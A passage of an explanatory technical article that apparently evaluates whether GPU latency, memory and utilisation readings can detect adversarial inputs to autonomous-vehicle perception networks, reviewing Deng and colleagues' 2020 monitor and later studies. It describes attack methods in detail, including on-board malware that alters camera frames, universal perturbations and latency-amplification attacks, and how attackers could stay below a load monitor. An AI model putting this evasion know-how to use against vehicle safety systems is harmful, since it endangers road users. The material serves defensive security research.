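# Detecting adversarial inputs in vehicles by monitoring latency, GPU memory and GPU utilisation

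## Onboard computation, adversarial inputs and what the counters measure

Drones, delivery robots and cars with automated driving functions carry a computer that turns sensor data into decisions about steering and speed. Neural networks do much of this processing, usually on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Someone can make these networks give a wrong or late result by deliberately altering the sensor data, for example with a sticker on a traffic sign or small changes to the pixels of a camera image. Sensor data altered in this way are called an adversarial input.

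Most defences examine the image or change the network, but a defence can also monitor the computer. If an attack makes the processor run longer or use more memory, a small monitoring program could raise an alarm using readings that the machine already produces. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a monitor for vehicles, based on the time per prediction, the GPU memory in use and the GPU utilisation (roughly, the share of time the GPU is busy). *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring* (Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2021) notes that this approach has the advantage of needing no access to the network or the images.

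Whether this monitoring can detect an attack depends on how the attack would change the load and whether the readings are fine-grained enough to show the change.

### One frame through the computer

A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers a new image every 33.3 milliseconds. The computer copies the image into memory, resizes it for the network, rescales the pixel values and runs the network. An object detector outputs a long list of candidate boxes for possible cars, pedestrians or signs, and each box has a position, a size and a score. Many boxes cover the same object, so a post-processing step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) compares their overlaps and deletes the duplicates. A tracker matches the remaining boxes to objects from earlier frames, which gives each object an identity and a speed. Finally, a planner picks a path, and a controller turns it into steering and braking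 commands.

Some driving models skip most of these steps. The models that Deng and colleagues attacked take a camera image and output a steering angle, with no boxes, NMS or tracker in between. This considerably affects what a monitor can measure.

The 33.3 ms between frames are the frame budget. A computer that needs longer than that for every frame has to drop frames or let them queue, and a queue makes each later result older. (Strictly, a pipeline can have the tracker busy with one frame while the network processes the next. The slowest stage then has to fit the budget, and the delay from camera to brakes can be longer than 33.3 ms.)

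Slack is the time left between the end of a job and its deadline. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow neural networks down, defines it as S = d − f, where d is the deadline and f is the time at which the job finishes. Negative slack means a missed deadline. With a deadline of 33.3 ms, a detector that finishes in 20 ms has 13.3 ms of slack, so an attack that adds 10 ms changes the load without causing a missed deadline. Slack does not measure how much lateness a vehicle can tolerate, and Gu and colleagues stress that perception has no universal deadline. The deadline varies with speed, sensor rate, braking distance, system architecture and control policy. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers one metre during each 33.3 ms frame.

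A vehicle also has less room for extra computation than a server because its power, memory and cooling are limited. *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, by Bouhlal and Brust, includes a sample reading from a Jetson board, a small NVIDIA computer for robots, drones and similar machines. The reading shows about 16 GB of total memory with 3.2 GB in use, a GPU load of 62%, a GPU temperature of 55 °C and 1.43 watts on the power line that feeds the GPU.

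Heat directly affects timing. In its manual for the monitoring tool nvidia-smi, NVIDIA describes a thermal protection that cuts the GPU's clock speed by a factor of two or more when the chip gets too hot. A detector that takes 20 ms at full clock speed, and whose speed depends mainly on that clock, would then need about 40 ms and miss its deadline without any attack.

### Adversarial inputs and what the attacker knows

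In the standard description, an attacker adds a perturbation δ to an image x, small enough that a person would not notice it. If the network f is a classifier, the attack succeeds when f(x + δ) is a different class from f(x). A steering model outputs a number, so Deng and colleagues count an attack as successful when it changes the predicted angle by more than a set threshold. Some adversarial inputs are easy to see, such as a coloured patch on a road sign, which works because people looking at it would not guess its effect on the network.

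These are misprediction attacks, which are meant to produce a wrong output, whatever their effect on running time. A latency attack is meant to slow processing. Gu and colleagues classify misprediction attacks as a threat to integrity and latency attacks as a threat to availability. They note that a latency attack may leave the output unchanged, often by design. A check on the quality of the detections could then miss it entirely, which is one reason to monitor timing.

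Researchers also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the network. Deng and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker knows every detail of the network, including its training data, architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradients show how to change each pixel to push the output in a chosen direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and collect outputs. The attacker can then train a substitute network on those input and output pairs and mount a white-box attack on the substitute. The resulting images sometimes also fool the real target, a property called transferability. Gu and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker knows the architecture but not the exact parameters. They also report black-box attacks that need only the system's response time.

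None of these labels specifies where the computation takes place, which is what matters for a load monitor. An attacker can compute a white-box perturbation on a desktop machine weeks in advance and print it on a sticker. The vehicle's computer then receives an adversarial image without running any of the attacker's code. A universal perturbation is also computed in advance, but the same fixed alteration works on many different images.

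### Three ways an attack could change the load

Discussions of load monitoring often run together three different mechanisms:

- an attack program runs on the vehicle's own GPU, and the program itself is the extra load;
- the input makes the perception pipeline do more work;
- the pipeline does the same number of operations, but on different values, and these change the power draw or the behaviour of the memory caches.

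The simplest case is an attack program running on board the vehicle. Deng and colleagues built their monitor on the idea that generating adversarial examples in real time may cause a spike in resource use. A spike is likely because a k-step gradient attack has to run the network forwards and backwards k times before the driving model processes the altered frame. The attack also needs more memory, because the backward runs use intermediate results from every layer, which ordinary inference can discard as it goes.

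Such a monitor detects an unexpected program on the computer, which an attacker must already have broken in to put there. If the attacker uses a ready-made image instead, there is no attack program for the monitor to measure.

Extra work can arise in the pipeline without an intruder, but only if a component's workload depends on the content of the image. A plain neural network's workload does not. A convolutional layer, the basic building block of image networks, slides a small grid of weights over its input and multiplies and adds at every position. A layer with 3 × 3 weights, 64 input channels and 64 output channels, working on a map of 160 × 160 positions, performs 160 × 160 × 64 × 64 × 9 multiplications, or about 944 million. This number depends on the shape of the layer, not on the pixel values, so an empty road, a brick wall and an adversarial image all require the same number of multiplications.

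Many of the values inside a network are zero, and some specialised accelerators and some software for sparse data skip them. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary dense GPU code generally does not skip arbitrary zeros. There is therefore no reason to expect a ready-made adversarial image to add any operations to a steering model that runs a fixed sequence of layers with such code.

The workload of several other components does depend on the input's content. Gu and colleagues call the general mechanism intermediate-work amplification, in which some stage inside the pipeline receives more objects than a normal input of the same size would produce.

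NMS is the best-studied case, because its running time grows with the number of candidate boxes it receives. An image that makes the detector propose thousands of phantom boxes therefore slows NMS down. Tracking comes next in the pipeline, and a tracker that compares every new detection with every existing track does n × m comparisons for n detections and m tracks. It also keeps each track for a while after the object disappears, so phantom objects can keep slowing the tracker after the altered frame has passed.

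LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points that is mostly empty space. Software usually divides this space into cells and processes only the occupied ones, so stray points in otherwise empty cells increase the number it has to process. Vehicles that share detections by radio are similarly exposed when they merge detections from other vehicles.

Early-exit networks have extra outputs partway through and stop as soon as one of them gives a high enough score. An input that keeps the early scores low makes the network run all its layers, which is the most computation it can do on one input. Text generation has a much higher limit. A model that describes a scene or reasons about it in words produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it emits a stop signal, so an input that delays the stop signal makes the whole run longer.

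The size of the effect in any of these depends on the limits that engineers have already set. If a detector passes at most 300 boxes to NMS, boxes beyond that limit add no NMS time. A misprediction attack that makes a detector overlook every car in view can even reduce the load, because it leaves fewer boxes to compare and fewer objects to track. The frame may then finish slightly early, and a monitor that raises an alarm only when the load goes up would miss the attack.

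The remaining mechanism, the same operations on different values, is the most speculative of the three, but a detector of ready-made images would have to rely on it whenever the network is a fixed sequence of layers. Zoppi and Ceccarelli observe that adversarial images activate different neurons than clean images do, and hypothesise that this alters the computational load on the GPU. If load means the number of operations, the arithmetic above rules that out for dense layers. Power use and running time can still vary, though. A circuit uses energy when its bits switch, so multiplying by zero tends to use less power than multiplying by a large number with many digits. Gu and colleagues also point out that cache behaviour, memory access patterns and memory bandwidth can make the running time vary even when the operation count is fixed.

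Any of this can affect latency only indirectly, for example if higher power draw forces the GPU to lower its clock to stay within the power limit, which makes the run take longer. These steps probably would not produce a large signal in an ordinary utilisation reading. Experiments are needed to determine whether they produce a small but usable one.

### Timing a frame

Inference latency is the time from a frame entering the network to its result being ready, including post-processing. Timing this from the main processor (CPU) can give inaccurate results, because the CPU only hands the work to the GPU. As NVIDIA's *Asynchronous Execution* explains, the call that starts a kernel (a function that runs on the GPU) returns at once, usually before the GPU has finished and possibly before it has begun. A CPU timer around that call may therefore measure only the time taken to launch the kernel. According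 to the documentation for PyTorch, the software framework in which Deng and colleagues built their driving models, time measurements without synchronisation are not accurate.

One remedy is to make the CPU wait until the GPU has finished before stopping the clock. The other is to place event markers in the GPU's queue of work, so that the GPU records a time stamp when it reaches each marker. NVIDIA's *Event Management* gives the resolution of these markers as about 0.5 microseconds, more than 60,000 times finer than a frame budget. But according to the same page, when a program uses several queues (called streams in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system), work from other queues can run between the two markers and inflate the measured time considerably.

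A timer gives one reading per frame and covers only the program in which the engineer placed it. The reading still depends on the rest of the device. If a second program competes for the GPU, the reading rises, whether that program is an attack or a map update. The reading also depends on which stages are timed. A timer that covers only the network leaves out NMS and tracking, the stages whose running time can increase the most.

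### What utilisation means

The standard tool on desktop, workstation and server cards is nvidia-smi. NVIDIA defines the tool's utilisation figure as the percentage of the past sample period during which at least one kernel was running. The sample period is between one sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), which documents the library underneath nvidia-smi, gives the same definition.

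The GPU utilisation figure from nvidia-smi measures the share of time that something is running, not how much of the chip is in use. A kernel that occupies a small part of the GPU for a whole second counts as 100%. If the perception software already keeps the GPU occupied without gaps, an attack program running alongside it cannot raise the figure. The tool also reports only whole percentages, as Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) noted in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*. They monitored a cluster of H100 cards for four weeks. Readings from hardware counters on those cards followed the power draw more closely than the nvidia-smi figure did. However, H100s are data-centre cards, and the cluster monitoring took only one sample a minute.

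A second figure, memory utilisation, is easy to confuse with the amount of memory allocated. It is the percentage of the sample period in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory, so a network that reserves nearly all the memory but rarely accesses it has low memory utilisation.

Querying the GPU more often does not shorten the sample period. Zoppi and Ceccarelli got a line of general GPU readings from nvidia-smi about every 30 ms. For the utilisation column, at least five consecutive lines fall within one sample period, even on a card with the shortest period. Those lines overlap or repeat one another, so they are not separate measurements of separate frames. Other columns, such as clock speed or power, may follow a different schedule. On recent cards, NVIDIA provides power both as the last measured value and as an average over the past second.

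The general utilisation figure covers all programs on the device. NVIDIA's process view, pmon, can separate the perception software from the rest. It reports each program's average utilisation since the last reading, but only at intervals of 1 to 10 seconds, or 30 to 300 frames at 30 frames per second. In Zoppi and Ceccarelli's setup, the query that lists running programs also refreshed about once a second. With these tools, only the whole-device figure can be read fairly quickly.

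Jetson boards come with a different tool, tegrastats. NVIDIA has also documented it for DRIVE, its line of in-vehicle computers, so it is the closer match to what a car would use. NVIDIA's *Tegrastats Utility* lists memory in use, load on each CPU core, temperatures, current and average power on each supply line, the share of memory bandwidth in use, and GPU load, which is labelled GR3D_FREQ. The tool prints a line every 1,000 ms by default, but Bouhlal and Brust set the interval to 10 ms.

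It is not entirely clear what a GPU load reading taken every 10 ms measures. The manual defines the figure as "Proportion of GPU activation time in a period" but does not give the length of the period. In *Looking for details on Tegrastats GPU Utilization*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, joni.suominen asked how long the period is, mentioning that the sample period of nvidia-smi is known, and was told that tegrastats reports average usage within the period. In another thread, *How to read tegrastats gpu utilisation values*, a user who had seen the figure jump between 0% and 99% every few seconds was told that it shows the status at run time, and was advised to sample at short intervals and average the results.

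These replies are hard to reconcile. If the figure is an average over the print interval, each line printed at 10 ms intervals gives the average over those 10 ms, but if the board refreshes an internal value on its own schedule, reading it every 10 ms may return old numbers. Anyone building a monitor on this figure would have to test it on the board they plan to use, for instance by running a load of known length and checking when the reading changes.

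According to *How the GPU utilization of Jetson TX2 is measured?*, a thread about an older board, the GPU utilisation value comes from one system file for the whole GPU. Tegrastats therefore cannot separate an attack program's load from the detector's, and a monitor has only the total to go on. That total also depends on clock speed. If heat or a power limit halves the clock, the same work keeps the GPU busy for about twice as long, and a load of 40% becomes 80% with no added computation. Tegrastats prints the clock speed next to the percentage, and a monitor that ignores it will confuse a slowdown caused by heat with an attack.

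### Why memory in use can stay flat

The GPU memory counter measures how much memory a program has reserved. Frameworks reserve memory well ahead of need, so the reading often doesn't rise when an attack needs more memory.

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, by default reserves nearly all the GPU memory it can access when it starts, to avoid fragmentation. After that, nvidia-smi shows a nearly full card whether the network is idle, working normally or under attack. The reservation is included in the tool's memory figure, which Dell's *PowerEdge* guide to nvidia-smi describes as the total allocated by active contexts (roughly, individual programs' sessions on the GPU).

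PyTorch reserves less GPU memory, but the result is similar. It takes memory in blocks and keeps them for reuse when a calculation no longer needs them. PyTorch's documentation states that this unused memory still shows as used in nvidia-smi. The blocks can also be larger than the requests. *A guide to PyTorch's CUDA Caching Allocator* (zdevito, 2022) states that when PyTorch needs a new block, it takes 2 MB for a request under 1 MB, 20 MB for a request between 1 and 10 MB, and the next multiple of 2 MB for anything larger.

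Suppose a latency attack makes a detector produce 20,000 candidate boxes, each stored as six four-byte numbers: four for position and size, one for class and one for score. The list takes 480 kilobytes, which fits inside a single 2 MB block. The framework very likely has a block to spare, so the GPU memory reading does not change. The result depends on how the programmer wrote the NMS step. A version that stores the overlap of every box with every other box, again in four bytes each, needs 1.6 gigabytes for the same frame. That would certainly raise the reading, but only once, because PyTorch would keep the 1.6 GB afterwards and the reading would stay high through thousands of clean frames and any repeat of the attack.

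Experiments support this. In Zoppi and Ceccarelli's recordings, the network's process used a constant amount of memory while the network ran, and they left memory use out of their detector. On Bouhlal and Brust's Jetson board, the framework's reserve and the operating system's cache both kept growing during long runs over many images, until the computation stalled for lack of memory. They responded by clearing the reserve after every image and by alternating clean and altered images, so that any drift would affect both equally. This is sound experimental practice, but a vehicle with 33.3 ms per frame has good reason not to clear the reserve after every image, because the reserve saves the time that fresh allocations take.

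PyTorch provides more useful memory figures than nvidia-smi. It reports the memory that current data occupy (memory_allocated) separately from the memory it holds in reserve (memory_reserved), and it records the peak of each. Peak allocated memory would rise if the detector produced a very large number of boxes, even when nvidia-smi shows no change. However, a monitor can read this figure only from within the perception software, so it would lose the independence that made the idea attractive.

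The memory reading is most useful against an attack program that runs as a separate process. Such a program opens its own GPU session, usually loads its own copy of a network, and stores the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. On a desktop card, total memory use rises and the program appears in the process list. If the attacker's code runs inside the perception program, it can use memory that the framework has already reserved.

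### A 10 ms burst of extra work

The following example shows how much the choice of reading matters. A pipeline running at 30 frames per second has a budget of 33.3 ms per frame. If it keeps the GPU busy for 20 ms of each frame, its clean utilisation is 60%. If one frame needs an extra 10 ms of GPU work, that frame takes 30 ms of GPU time and still meets its budget.

| Reading | Clean frames | With the burst |
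|---|---|---|
| Timer around the whole frame | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| Busy share of a true 30 ms window | 56–67% | 89–100%, or about 83% twice |
| Utilisation over one sixth of a second | 60% | 66% |
| Utilisation over one second | 60% | 61% |

The timer shows a 50% increase on the affected frame. The 30 ms window does nearly as well, if it does average over 30 ms. On clean frames its reading varies between 56% and 67%, because the 30 ms windows and 33.3 ms frames shift relative to each other. The burst adds 33 percentage points when it falls inside one window, or 17 to each of two windows when it is split evenly between them. Averaged over one second, the burst adds one percentage point, the smallest change that nvidia-smi can display.

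Some "30 ms samples" are snapshots rather than averages, as a reading of the latest power value may be. A snapshot every 30 ms has a one-in-three chance of catching a 10 ms burst and otherwise misses it completely. A program that queries nvidia-smi for utilisation every 30 ms repeatedly reads the same average, taken over one of the longer periods in the bottom two rows of the table.

If every frame needs the extra 10 ms, the one-second figure rises from 60% to 90%, and even the slowest tool registers the increase, about a second late. The slow readings are therefore a reasonable way to find an attack program that runs for minutes or a sticker that stays in view for a long stretch of road, but a poor way to find one altered frame.

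All of this assumes that the extra work runs on the GPU. Some pipelines run NMS or tracking on the CPU, and the GPU sits idle during those steps. If a latency attack slows such a pipeline from 30 to 20 frames per second, the GPU does its 20 ms of work per frame 20 times a second instead of 30, so its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%.

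## The 2020 driving-model experiment: attacks computed on the vehicle's own GPU

Deng and colleagues published their monitor in March 2020 at PerCom, an IEEE conference on pervasive computing. They tested it and three other defences against five attacks. They expected attacks to cause a visible spike because a vehicle has little computing power to spare.

They trained three steering models. The smallest, Nvidia's DAVE-2, has 6.3 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Epoch, which did well in a public self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity, has 33.6 million. The largest, VGG16, is an image classifier that they adapted to output a steering angle, and it has 68.2 million. The images came from a camera on the front of a real car. They used 33,805 frames for training and 5,614 for testing, all scaled to 128 × 128 pixels.

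Steering angles in this dataset run from −1 to 1. The three models had a root-mean-square error of 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.21 for a model that always outputs zero. Deng and colleagues set the threshold for a successful attack at a change of 0.3, about three times the models' normal error.

Deng and colleagues ran the whole experiment on a desktop PC with an RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card, and did not test a vehicle or an embedded board. They took their three readings with and without each attack, using nvidia-smi for memory and utilisation.

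### Malware between the camera and the network

The experiment assumes the attacker already has a program running on the vehicle's computer. Deng and colleagues suggest that malware could get in while the vehicle is online and installing a software update. The malware intercepts each camera image, computes a perturbation for it and passes the altered image to the driving model. Any spike therefore comes from making the adversarial input.

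Deng and colleagues say malware with this much access would still make only small pixel changes because a driver would notice if the car's display showed arbitrary images. But the malware could also leave the images alone and change the steering or speed command after the network produces it, which takes almost no computation.

There is some evidence that attacking the images is effective enough to justify the effort. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023) simulated malware that tried to make a car hit the vehicle ahead. The malware ran in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in ordinary cars. When the emergency brake relied on the same camera images as the cruise control, altering the images caused a collision in 82.6% of runs. Altering the acceleration command succeeded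 in only 20.3%, because the brake still received a correct estimate of the distance.

So the threat is a reasonable one to defend against, although malware with enough access might also tamper with the monitor.

### Gradient steps and the load they cause

The five attacks differ mainly in how much they compute while the vehicle is driving.

IT-FGSM (iterative targeted fast gradient sign method) calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would move the steering angle towards the attacker's target. It then shifts each pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. Deng and colleagues repeated this gradient step five times per image.

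The attack they call Opt treats the perturbation δ as an optimisation problem and minimises

‖δ‖₂ + J(f(x + δ), f(x) + Δ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second, J, is a loss that measures how far the predicted angle is from the target, which is Δ = 0.3 away from the original prediction. Opt takes up to 100 gradient steps per image.

AdvGAN's heavy computation happens before the drive, when the attacker trains a second network, the generator, to turn a clean road image into an adversarial one. On the road, the malware runs the generator forwards once per image and computes no gradients.

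Opt_uni uses optimisation to produce a universal perturbation, and AdvGAN_uni uses a generator. On the road, the malware only has to add the stored perturbation to each frame. For a 128 × 128 colour image, this takes 49,152 additions, which is trivial for a GPU.

The overheads on the Epoch model follow this closely:

| Attack | Gradient steps per frame | Added time | Share of a 33.3 ms frame budget | Added GPU memory | Added utilisation | Success rate |
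|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 5 | 42.4 ms | 127% | 51% | 36 points | 59% |
| Opt | up to 100 | 104.9 ms | 315% | 51% | 32 points | 91% |
| AdvGAN | none | 5.3 ms | 16% | 4% | 1 point | 100% |
| Opt_uni | none | −0.07 ms | about 0 | 0.4% | 1 point | 100% |
| AdvGAN_uni | none | −0.13 ms | about 0 | 0.2% | 1 point | 99.8% |

Both gradient attacks take longer than the time allotted to one frame before the driving model starts on the altered image. Malware that ran IT-FGSM on every frame would keep the pipeline below 24 frames per second, and Opt would keep it below 10. A simple timer that raises an alarm when a steering command is late would detect this without any GPU readings. But if the driving model normally finishes in 20 ms, AdvGAN brings the total to about 25 ms, which still meets the deadline.

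The added time depends on the number of gradient steps, but it isn't proportional to the step limits. IT-FGSM takes about 8.5 ms per step on Epoch. At that rate, Opt's 105 ms would cover about 12 steps, not the 100 it is allowed. Opt probably stops early on most images, since Deng and colleagues set the limit for cases where it finds no solution in reasonable time, but its steps could also be faster. If it does stop early, its load varies from image to image, which the average in the table doesn't show.

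Memory behaves differently, because each step can reuse the space the previous step needed for its intermediate results. That would explain why Opt and IT-FGSM both add 51% on Epoch. The explanation fits VGG16 less well, where IT-FGSM adds 10% and Opt adds 18%.

The readings show very little about the three attacks without gradients. Adding a fixed pattern cannot make a prediction faster, so the negative times must be measurement error, of about a tenth of a millisecond. AdvGAN's 5.3 ms is well above that. But like the other two attacks, AdvGAN raises utilisation by exactly one percentage point on all three driving models, which is the smallest step nvidia-smi displays.

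AdvGAN's memory signal is also weak. The attack increases memory use by 3.1% on the Nvidia model, compared with 2.1% for AdvGAN_uni. Deng and colleagues conclude that the monitor can detect AdvGAN "to some extent", and they seem to base this mostly on latency.

IT-FGSM is easy for the monitor to detect, but it is also the weakest attack. The last column of the table shows that it succeeds 59% of the time on Epoch, 32% on the Nvidia model and 16% on VGG16, while the universal perturbations succeed at least 96% of the time on every model. An attacker who switches from IT-FGSM to a universal perturbation therefore succeeds more often and no longer produces the load signal.

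However, Deng and colleagues found that Opt_uni distorts the image more than the other attacks do, and a universal perturbation works well only if the attacker has the target model in advance. When they computed perturbations on one driving model and used them on another, the success rate averaged about 4%, although one combination reached 30%.

Neither problem looks very serious for this kind of attacker. Someone who can install malware can perhaps copy the model too, or buy or rent a car with the same software, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. Universal perturbations have also improved. *UniAda* (2026) describes an invisible one that targets both steering and acceleration. On three driving systems, it increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than its closest competitor.

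### Whether the overheads amount to detection

Deng and colleagues write that the monitor can "effectively detect" IT-FGSM and Opt. Their evidence is the table of average overheads. A detector also needs a threshold, and judging the detector requires knowing what share of attacked frames and what share of clean frames exceed that threshold. The paper reports none of these for the hardware monitor, nor how much the readings vary between clean frames.

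This hardly matters for a jump of 42 ms on an otherwise idle desktop, since almost any sensible threshold would catch it. It matters more for smaller signals, such as the 12% rise in memory and 17-point rise in utilisation that IT-FGSM caused on the Nvidia model, because a vehicle's other programs could plausibly cause changes of that size.

The readings also differ between models in ways that are hard to predict. IT-FGSM raised memory use by 51% on Epoch but by only about 10% on both the much smaller Nvidia model and the larger VGG16. An engineer would have to set the threshold separately for each driving model, and probably recheck it after each software update.

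The slow sampling of nvidia-smi is less of a handicap here because an attacker who has to alter many frames in a row gives even a one-second average time to rise. Deng and colleagues chose the 0.3 threshold partly because an error of that size, kept up over time, takes the car clearly off its path. Their table has no results for short bursts of altered frames, though.

There is also a problem with the latency figures themselves. These are the added times for the other two models, in milliseconds:

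| Attack | Nvidia model | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 61.59 | 61.59 |
| Opt | 104.55 | 243.64 |
| AdvGAN | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| Opt_uni | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| AdvGAN_uni | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Four of the five values are identical to the hundredth of a millisecond. Some agreement is natural, because AdvGAN's generator does the same work whichever driving model it attacks, and the universal values are so close to zero that they could match by chance. The IT-FGSM match is suspicious, because IT-FGSM has to run the driving model forwards and backwards, and VGG16 has eleven times as many parameters as the Nvidia model. Opt does the same kind of work and takes more than twice as long on VGG16.

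Most likely, someone copied values from one model's rows to the other's. The paper seems to contain a second error of this kind. One table lists the success rates of Opt_uni and AdvGAN on the Epoch model as 100% each, while another lists them as 99.9% and 99.5%, which are the Nvidia model's figures.

Epoch's latencies show no such duplication, so the main pattern still holds. The 61.59 ms could belong to either of the other two models. VGG16 is perhaps the better guess, because Epoch is larger than the other candidate and needed only 42 ms, but parameter count is a rough guide to running time.

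The same paper has proper detection figures for another defence, feature squeezing. This method simplifies the image, by reducing the number of colours or smoothing neighbouring pixels, and runs the driving model again on the result. A clean image should give nearly the same steering angle after simplification. If the angle changes by more than a threshold, the detector treats the image as adversarial.

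With a threshold of 0.01, feature squeezing caught almost all attacks but also flagged 40% of clean images. With 0.05, which Deng and colleagues considered the best setting, it detected 78% of attacks with 5% false positives. If each frame can trigger an alarm by itself, that means 1.5 false alarms per second at 30 frames per second, which is still far too many for a vehicle. Feature squeezing also requires at least one extra run of the network per frame. But its error rates are known, and it detects universal perturbations, which the hardware monitor almost entirely misses.

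Deng and colleagues recommend combining several defences. The hardware monitor adds limited protection to such a combination because it covers the same attacks, IT-FGSM and Opt, as adversarial training (retraining the model with adversarial images included) and defensive distillation (training a new model partly on the old model's internal outputs). Distillation cut IT-FGSM's success rate on Epoch from about 60% to nearly 10%. Of the four defences, only feature squeezing offered much protection against AdvGAN and the universal attacks.

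### What later work has made of the proposal

Macquarie University's publication record for the paper by Deng and colleagues lists 147 citations, but later work has rarely adopted the monitor in its original form. Zoppi and Ceccarelli, whose detector also reads GPU counters, discussed it in 2021. They used ready-made images in their experiments and did not see the memory spikes. They suggested that the 2020 spikes may have come from defences running during the attacks.

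That explanation does not fit the results very well. A defence running in the background should add load under all five attacks, but the large overheads appear only under the two that compute gradients. Zoppi and Ceccarelli also describe the 2020 method as using static thresholds, which is too generous because the 2020 paper sets no threshold for the hardware readings.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed attacks and defences for self-driving cars in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*. Three of them had worked on the 2020 paper, but the survey neither cites it nor lists the hardware monitor among its defences. This is a little surprising, because the survey calls for real-time detection that places no extra burden on the vehicle's computer, and reading a few counters adds almost none. It also proposes moving detection to cloud or roadside servers. The survey may omit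 the monitor because the monitor detects malware, and the survey largely leaves aside malware and other cyberattacks.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested defences on OpenPilot's driving model and a stop-sign detector. They tried image processing, adversarial training and two newer learning methods, but not hardware monitoring.

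Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) came closest to repeating the 2020 measurements on vehicle-class hardware, in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. They used a small robot car with a Jetson Orin NX board and a network that steers it along a track. As in the 2020 experiment, the attacks ran as software on the compromised vehicle. They ran ten trials per attack, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack.

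FGSM, which took a single gradient step per frame, increased processing time by 24% and memory by 42%. PGD, a related attack, took ten steps on every third frame and increased processing time by 3,360% and memory by about 100%. In a log excerpt from before the attack starts, frames take 17 to 22 ms to process. If those frames are typical, PGD added more than half a second, which is at least 17 times the time available for each frame. The frame rate fell by 68.5%.

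This supports the idea that gradient attacks computed on board are conspicuous, and suggests they are even more so on a small computer. However, the memory percentages are somewhat inflated because Nguyen and colleagues compare the peak under attack with a base level of 89.3 MB, when memory also peaked at 94.7 MB in normal driving. Compared with that normal peak, FGSM added 34% and PGD 88%.

Two of the other attacks Nguyen and colleagues tested did not need gradients and barely changed the load. One changed the network's output before it reached the motors. It added 2% to processing time, and memory use peaked at 91.1 MB, below the peak in normal driving. This attack caused the largest average steering deviation of any they tested, although the deviation varied widely between trials. The other attack projected false lane lines onto the track, which requires no access to the computer, and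 processing time was slightly shorter than normal. They propose using such differences to recognise attacks, but they did not build or test a detector.

They also did not report GPU utilisation, which may not always reveal a foreign program. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) includes readings from an NVIDIA L40S card under several workloads. During a workload that imitated a cryptocurrency miner, reported utilisation was zero while the processor clock stayed at about 2,400 MHz. This result may depend on how the imitation was written, and an attack that computes gradients uses the GPU quite differently.

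Attackers can also make per-frame attacks need much less computation. In the OpenPilot study, Zhou and colleagues altered only a patch on the vehicle ahead. They kept the patch from one frame to the next, moving and resizing it as that vehicle moved in the image, so the attack only had to improve an existing patch at each frame. With safety interventions switched off, this attack caused a collision in all 1,000 simulated runs. A standard gradient attack, limited to five steps to keep up with the camera, failed in 46.6% of them.

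On a Comma 3, the device that runs OpenPilot in real cars, finding the vehicle ahead took about 10.1 ms per frame and the rest of the attack took 1.52 ms. OpenPilot processes 20 frames per second, so the full attack takes up about 23% of the 50 ms available for each frame. Malware in a system that already detects vehicles could reuse those detections and skip the first step, reducing the attack's share to about 3%.

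Zhou and colleagues also describe variants in which the attacker computes the patch on a separate wireless device or a remote server instead of the vehicle's main computer, and reads and replaces camera images over the vehicle's internal network. The monitored GPU would then do none of the attacker's computation.

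## GPU counter readings while networks process ready-made adversarial images

The large overheads in the 2020 experiment came from attack programs running on the monitored GPU. When the image is prepared in advance, the monitor can only measure the perception network running normally. A fixed sequence of layers performs the same number of operations on every image, so any signal would have to come from a subtler effect, such as a change in power draw.

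Two groups tested under controlled conditions whether GPU readings reveal adversarial images, and they got opposite results. Zoppi and Ceccarelli detected most attacks better than chance on a workstation card. Bouhlal and Brust found that a detector using readings from a Jetson board did no better than guessing. The Jetson result is more relevant to vehicles and its experiment is harder to fault, although the board's power sensor may have been too slow to show a small effect.

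### Warm-up and the order of the images

GPU readings drift during a long run, and a detector can misclassify the drift as an attack. The card in the 2021 experiment typically started at about 30 °C and warmed to more than 60 °C. If a researcher ran all the clean images first and the adversarial ones afterwards, a detector could separate them by temperature alone, which would give high accuracy in the experiment but be useless in a vehicle. Leaving out the temperature reading does not fully fix this, because a hot chip leaks more current and so draws more power for the same work.

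Zoppi and Ceccarelli foresaw the problem and switched between clean and adversarial images every 15 seconds. They also removed the time stamps so that a detector could not learn when each attack ran. Bouhlal and Brust ran into the problem when they processed the images one type at a time, because GPU warm-up and the growing memory reserve both affected the readings. They then changed to a round-robin order, in which the board processes the clean version and every altered version of one image before moving on to the next.

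Both orders spread the drift over clean and altered images, but they leave different patterns in the data that may explain part of the disagreement.

### Fifteen-second blocks on a workstation card

Zoppi and Ceccarelli used a Quadro RTX 5000 card and three standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (colour photos, 32 × 32) and STL-10 (colour photos, 96 × 96). They trained four classifiers on each collection, ranging from tutorial networks with two convolutional layers to well-known larger designs such as ResNet18 and DenseNet121. They generated the adversarial images beforehand with eight white-box and six black-box attacks, and added sets of all-black and all-white images as extreme cases.

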